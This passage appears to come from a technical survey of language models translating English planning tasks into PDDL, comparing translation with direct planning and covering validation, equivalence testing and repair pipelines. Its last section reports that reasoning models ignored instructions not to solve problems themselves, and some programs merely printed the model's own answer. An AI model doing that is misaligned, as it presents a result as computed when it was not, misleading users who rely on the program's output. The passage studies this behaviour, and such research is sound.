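valid(*s*, *g*) ⟹ solve(*s*, *g*) is executable from *s* and ends in a state satisfying *g*

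Here `solve` is the model's program and `valid` is a set of conditions the user supplies. In Spanner, for instance, there must be at least as many spanners as nuts, and the corridor must not loop back on itself. An ordinary program converts the PDDL into Lean, so the language model cannot change the rules.

The method produced proofs for 12 of 13 domains, including Miconic and Spanner, in under an hour each. The exception was Transport, where the program passed all its tests but the model could not complete a proof. The team started from the earlier study's strategies and left out two domains because it was hard to specify which of their tasks were solvable. Still, the result is a big change from 2023, when GPT-4's programs for Miconic hardly ever worked.

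### What LLM+P can say about the errors

Liu and colleagues do not appear to have replied to Kambhampati's group. The September 2023 revision of LLM+P, which predates LLM-Modulo, cites Guan and colleagues in a list of related work but does not discuss the errors. Any reply on behalf of Liu and colleagues has to be inferred from how their method works.

GPT-4 could not make any of the 59 errors in LLM+P, because an expert writes the domain file. But an expert can forget a precondition too, and nothing in the method would catch it. GPT-4 still writes the problem file, and a correct domain file does not prevent errors there, such as the disconnected tiles in Floortile.

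The worked example helps GPT-4 use the right names and format. It is less reliable for showing GPT-4 what must be true before an action, since GPT-4 did not apply the condition for picking up a block to picking up a plate.

Validators and automatic repair are natural additions. *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025), another version of Tantakoun and colleagues' survey, presents L2P, a Python library that adapts LLM-Modulo's loop to writing PDDL files instead of plans. Such a loop would address the complaint about a one-way pipeline while keeping the planner. The basic division of labour still has supporters. Saraiva and Kirste (2026), in *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models*, cite several studies for the view that models should make planners easier to use rather than replace them.

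But debugging worked so well in Delivery because the PDDL was right, so VAL could check the program against it. In translation, the PDDL itself may be wrong. A model can use error messages from a parser or a planner to repair the file, but a solvable file that describes the wrong task produces no such message, and its plan would pass VAL. LLM-Modulo has this limit too, and Kambhampati and colleagues are careful to call a plan that passes VAL "guaranteed correct by its model". The Lean proofs also depend on the PDDL and on the user's conditions. Silveira and Martins, among others, faced the same difficulty in 2026 when they worked on repairing problem files automatically.

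The user has to do the remaining checking, because only they know what they meant. Translating the PDDL back into English lets them check it without learning PDDL, but a missing condition is hard to spot because no sentence mentions it. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that people may approve a faulty domain file by mistake, and that a robot could then act on it.

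## Whether the translated problem matches what the user asked, 2024 to 2026

Suppose blocks `a` and `b` are on the table and a user asks a robot to put `b` on `a`. The goal should be `(on b a)`, but the language model writes `(on a b)`. The file still parses, and a planner solves it in two steps:

```
1 (pick-up a)
2 (stack a b)
```

If the problem file misstates the user's request, VAL can accept a plan that has the robot put the wrong block on top. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the problem file with the request or with a correct file for the same task.

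### Comparing files as graphs

Benchmarks supply such a correct file, called the reference. A word-for-word comparison with it would reject many good translations, because facts can come in any order and objects can have other names. Two goals can also mean the same thing even if one lists more facts. In the two-block task, once `b` is on `a`, `a` must be on the table, `b` must be clear and the hand must be empty, so a goal that lists all four facts is equivalent to `(on b a)` alone.

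*Planetarium* avoids this problem by turning each problem file into a graph. Every object and fact becomes a node, and edges run from each fact to the objects in it. Each edge is labeled with the predicate's name, the object's position in the fact, and whether the fact belongs to the initial state or the goal. A program adds to each goal any facts that must be true whenever that goal is reached. It then tries to pair the objects of one file with those of the other so that all the nodes and edges match. If the user asks for a tower of three blocks without saying which, the program compares the initial states and the goals separately, so it accepts a tower of any three blocks.

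*Planetarium* proves that this test is correct under its definition of equivalence. But adding the implied facts efficiently takes special code for each domain, which the paper provides only for Blocksworld, Gripper and a simplified Floortile.

The definition also ignores object names, so the test can accept a wrong file. In the two-block task, swapping `a` and `b` leaves the initial state unchanged and turns the wrong goal into the right one, so the test would accept the reversed file. If a third block had been on `a` at the start, no renaming would make the two files match, and the test would catch the error.

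In the 2024 test, GPT-4o was given the domain file and an English description but no example, and 94.4% of the files it wrote were solvable but only 24.8% were correct. A significant portion of the errors came from models declaring types for objects when the domain file had none, as GPT-4 did in LLM+P's five-block task, rather than from misreading the task. Many descriptions were also abstract, such as a request to invert every stack, so the model had to work out the individual facts. Even after training on the benchmark's own examples, the best model reached only 34.2% correct.

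### Checking and repairing files without a reference

A system in everyday use has no reference file. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), whose team includes Silveira and Martins, built a pipeline that decides without one whether to accept a problem file. A language model receives the domain file and the description and writes the problem file, which must then pass four checks:

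1. A parser can read it.
2. It declares all its objects and uses the domain's predicates and types correctly.
3. A planner solves it, and VAL accepts the plan.
4. A critic, which is a language model with a different prompt, finds no mismatch between the file and the English description.

If a check fails, the model gets its draft back with a list of the problems and instructions to change as little as possible. It has three attempts in all, and the loop stops early if the model returns the file unchanged. The team compared the files with the references only after the loop had ended.

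The table gives the percentage of files that the pipeline accepted, followed by the percentage that matched the reference. Each cell covers about 60 tasks, and the prompts contained one worked example. In the first two rows, a file matches if it passes *Planetarium*'s test. In the other two, its contents must be exactly the same as the reference's, apart from the order of facts and the names of objects.

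| Tasks | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium | 58.3 / 41.7 | 98.3 / 98.3 | 100 / 100 |
| The same three domains from another benchmark | 75.0 / 71.4 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Depot, Logistics and Satellite | 48.3 / 65.0 | 100 / 98.3 | 100 / 66.7 |
| Numeric and temporal tasks | 73.3 / 6.7 | 96.7 / 13.3 | 100 / 21.7 |

On the Planetarium tasks, the two stronger models made almost no mistakes. Repair contributed little, because at least 96% of their first drafts already matched. But the tasks were small. Those in the first two rows averaged about 18 facts, while over 97% of the problems in the full benchmark have more than 20. Easier tasks and a worked example therefore partly explain the rise from GPT-4o's 24.8%, but the rise is too large for them to explain all of it.

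The poor result in the last row is for tasks in which actions take time or use up quantities such as fuel, and the problem file must also state what to minimise. A file that differs from the reference is not necessarily wrong, because the same task can be written correctly in several ways. On the Planetarium tasks, for example, all the files Opus 4.7 wrote without a worked example passed the equivalence test, but only 76.7% passed the strict comparison.

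In Depot, Logistics and Satellite, the pipeline accepted all of GPT-5.5's files with or without an example, but the example raised the match rate from 66.7% to 98.3%. This is most likely because it showed GPT-5.5 the conventions used in the benchmark's own files.

Numeric and temporal tasks have no equivalence test, so nobody knows how many of the mismatches are errors, though some certainly are. In one task, the description included the requirement that a rover recharge as little as possible. GPT-4.1 mini left this out of the file, and the critic accepted the file anyway.

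The critic is the only one of the four checks that takes the user's request into account, and with GPT-4.1 mini it was not very accurate. Rosa and colleagues inspected 24 files by hand and agreed with the critic on 13. It had accepted nine faithful files and three unfaithful ones, and rejected eight faithful files and four unfaithful ones. Since 17 of the 24 were faithful, a critic that accepted every file would have been right more often on this sample. In one wrong rejection, the critic's reason was that a crate could not be clear while it was on top of another crate, although "clear" only means that nothing is on top of the crate in question.

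Bad criticism also makes translations worse, because the model revises its PDDL in response. In the Depot, Logistics and Satellite domains, repair lowered GPT-4.1 mini's match rate from 71.7% to 65.0%.

The team did not report a similar audit for the stronger models. When GPT-5.5 worked on the Planetarium tasks without an example, the pipeline accepted every file, but about four of the 59 failed the equivalence test. So the pipeline probably still accepts a few unfaithful files.

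### Goals in people's own words

The descriptions in these benchmarks are tidier than what people usually write. Balyo and colleagues used 90 goals written by employees of their company, Filuta AI, which applies planning to video game testing. More than half came from people who had never written PDDL and had not seen the domain files. The domains could express 45 of the goals, such as "Fire the gun at least once, then reload it", but not the other 45, such as "Jump ten times".

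The prompt contained the domain file and a list of objects, and the model wrote either a PDDL goal or a short explanation of why there could not be one. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with 96% correct, and GPT-4.1 did worst, with 92%. Each model wrote a goal for between two and four of the impossible requests. These errors are the dangerous ones because a planner may then find a plan for something the user never asked for. They are much rarer than in 2023, when GPT-3.5 readily invented objects such as oranges. The prompt also helped, since an early version produced many more of these errors until the team listed reasons why a goal might be inexpressible.

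There are some reasons to discount these scores. The company has an interest in the method, and the team refined the prompt through trial runs that may have included some of the same goals. Some of the goals were easy. The four parking goals all describe the same arrangement of cars, and each names every car and its place. For the impossible goals, any answer that said the goal was impossible counted as correct, whatever its explanation.

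The scores above 92% in Balyo and colleagues' test are compatible with GPT-4.1 mini's 41.7% on the Planetarium tasks. Balyo and colleagues had the model write only the goal, whereas a whole problem file also contains the initial state, and a single wrong fact makes the file wrong. If a model got each fact right 99% of the time, independently of the others, a goal with five facts would be right 95% of the time and a file with 50 facts only 61% of the time. The scoring was also more forgiving, because a PDDL expert reviewed every goal that differed from the reference and accepted it if it was correct. Most of the models were also stronger than GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 also score above 90% on *Planetarium*'s test when they write whole files for small classical tasks.

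### Whether current models still need the planner

LLM+P was a response to models that could not plan. If they now can, the detour through PDDL may not be worth the trouble.

Corrêa and colleagues provide the best evidence that language models can solve PDDL problems without a planner. They created 45 new tasks in each of eight competition domains, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and the plan validator VAL checked its plan. Of the 360 tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, the best planner solved 234 and GPT-5 solved 205. GPT-5's total was about the same as that of LAMA, an older planner that researchers often use as a baseline.

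Results varied widely between domains. In Childsnack, which involves making and serving sandwiches, Gemini solved 44 tasks and the best planner solved 31. In Rovers, which involves coordinating planetary vehicles, Gemini solved 16 and the best planner solved 34. Replacing all the names with random strings lowered Gemini's total only to 231, but lowered GPT-5's to 152. Gemini often recognised well-known domains even without their names, but this cannot explain the whole result, because it did nearly as well as before in the four domains it never recognised.

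Language models did less well in other tests. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on training models to write PDDL, Claude 4.6 planned directly in three domains with success rates of 56.1% to 97.9%, and GPT-5.2 with rates of 6.2% to 64.2%. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Larger size and longer reasoning made the models better at judging whether an action is possible and what it changes, but hardly better at judging which situations can ever be reached or which facts must be true at some point in every plan. That may not hold for the much larger models that Corrêa and colleagues tested.

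Planners keep some advantages even when language models match their scores. They typically solve a task within seconds on one processor core, while the models need clusters of specialised chips. Corrêa and colleagues counted any valid plan as a success, but they consider planners still far ahead at finding optimal plans. A model's plan is not guaranteed to be valid, although VAL can check it afterwards.

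But VAL needs PDDL files, and so did the models in this experiment, which started from correct ones. The result shows that a model can sometimes replace the planner, but it doesn't show that a model can replace the translation. A user who has only an English description and wants a checked plan still needs a faithful PDDL file, whichever program finds the plan.

### Translating and planning from the same English text

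In *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, Huang and Zhang (2024) gave models an English description and had them either plan directly or write the PDDL domain and problem files for a planner. The second task is harder than LLM+P's because the model also writes the domain file and gets no worked example. Huang and Zhang used VAL to check every plan against the reference files, so a translation could differ from the reference as long as its plan worked.

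The table gives the number of correct plans out of 100, first for translating and then for planning directly. The PDDL-like descriptions list every precondition and effect, while the natural ones leave out what a reader would assume. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

| Tasks and wording | GPT-4o | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
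|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, PDDL-like | 89 / 29 | 94 / 96 | 84 / 86 |
| Blocksworld, natural | 60 / 33 | 68 / 87 | 81 / 91 |
| Blocksworld, nonsensical names, PDDL-like | 70 / 0 | 95 / 74 | 54 / 21 |
| Logistics, PDDL-like | 13 / 0 | 47 / 21 | 64 / 22 |
| Logistics, natural | 2 / 1 | 7 / 14 | 9 / 12 |
| Barman, PDDL-like | 0 / 3 | 0 / 19 | 2 / 22 |

GPT-4o nearly always did better by translating problems into PDDL than by planning directly. The reasoning models also did better by translating when the names were nonsensical, and in Logistics when the description was PDDL-like. With natural descriptions, they did better by planning directly. This weakens the case for translation, because people who can write a PDDL-like description, with preconditions and effects, need the least help with PDDL.

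Natural Logistics also has the widest gap between solvable files and correct plans. DeepSeek-R1 wrote solvable files for 51 of the 100 tasks, but only nine of the resulting plans worked. In Blocksworld, models often omitted the fact that a block was clear, because a natural description gives only its position on top of a stack. Among the open models, the most common mistake behind a wrong plan was swapping the two blocks in the preconditions of `stack`, an error similar to the reversed goal.

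Translation works better than direct planning on large problems. In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) supplied the domain file, as LLM+P does, and tested Blocksworld tasks with 5 to 100 blocks. By 30 blocks, all three of their models solved at most 20% of the tasks when planning directly. Gemini 3 Flash, used as a translator, scored 100% at every size up to 100 blocks.

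The comparison slightly favors translation. The planner ran out of time on the larger tasks, so the team counted a task as solved if the translated problem file matched the reference, whereas direct planning had to produce an actual plan. Current models can also exceed 20%, since Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of Corrêa and colleagues' 45 Blocksworld tasks, though it started from PDDL.

Jiang and colleagues also suspected that these descriptions were too convenient, because each sentence corresponded to a line of PDDL. People are more likely to say in one sentence that all the even-numbered blocks out of 10,000 are in one stack, which takes thousands of lines in a problem file. On tasks like this, translation often got worse as the tasks grew. In the sandwich domain, the two stronger models scored 80% and 90% with 300 children but could not complete the files for 1,000.

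The remedy was to have the model write a short Python program that generates the problem file. The best models then made no errors at any size in the main benchmark. This resembles Agarwal and Sreepathy's solution for Floortile, except that the model writes the program instead of an expert.

Outside PDDL, translation has done worse. Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025), in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, tested six models on scheduling tasks and logic puzzles. Writing a program to find the answer did worse than answering directly in 15 of 24 combinations of model and task. Most of the errors in meaning the team examined were wrongly stated constraints, such as a meeting window that ended at 16:00 instead of 18:00.

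Reasoning models also mix translating with planning. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026), three such models were told to write a program that would solve the problem, and not to solve it themselves. In 85% of cases, they worked on the solution anyway before writing the program. Most of the programs then computed the answer from scratch, so the earlier work was only wasted effort. But 9% of the programs that ran reused some or all of the model's own answer. In cases where the model's answer was wrong, none of the 19 programs that just printed it was correct, compared with 32% of the 84 that searched for a solution.

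The models' habit of solving the problem while translating it was weakest for Blocksworld in PDDL, where it appeared in about half the cases and took up only 4% of the reasoning on average. Telling the models not to solve the problem reduced the habit by only about a quarter. Replacing the problem's values with placeholders, and giving the program the real values only when it ran, removed 97% of it without lowering accuracy.
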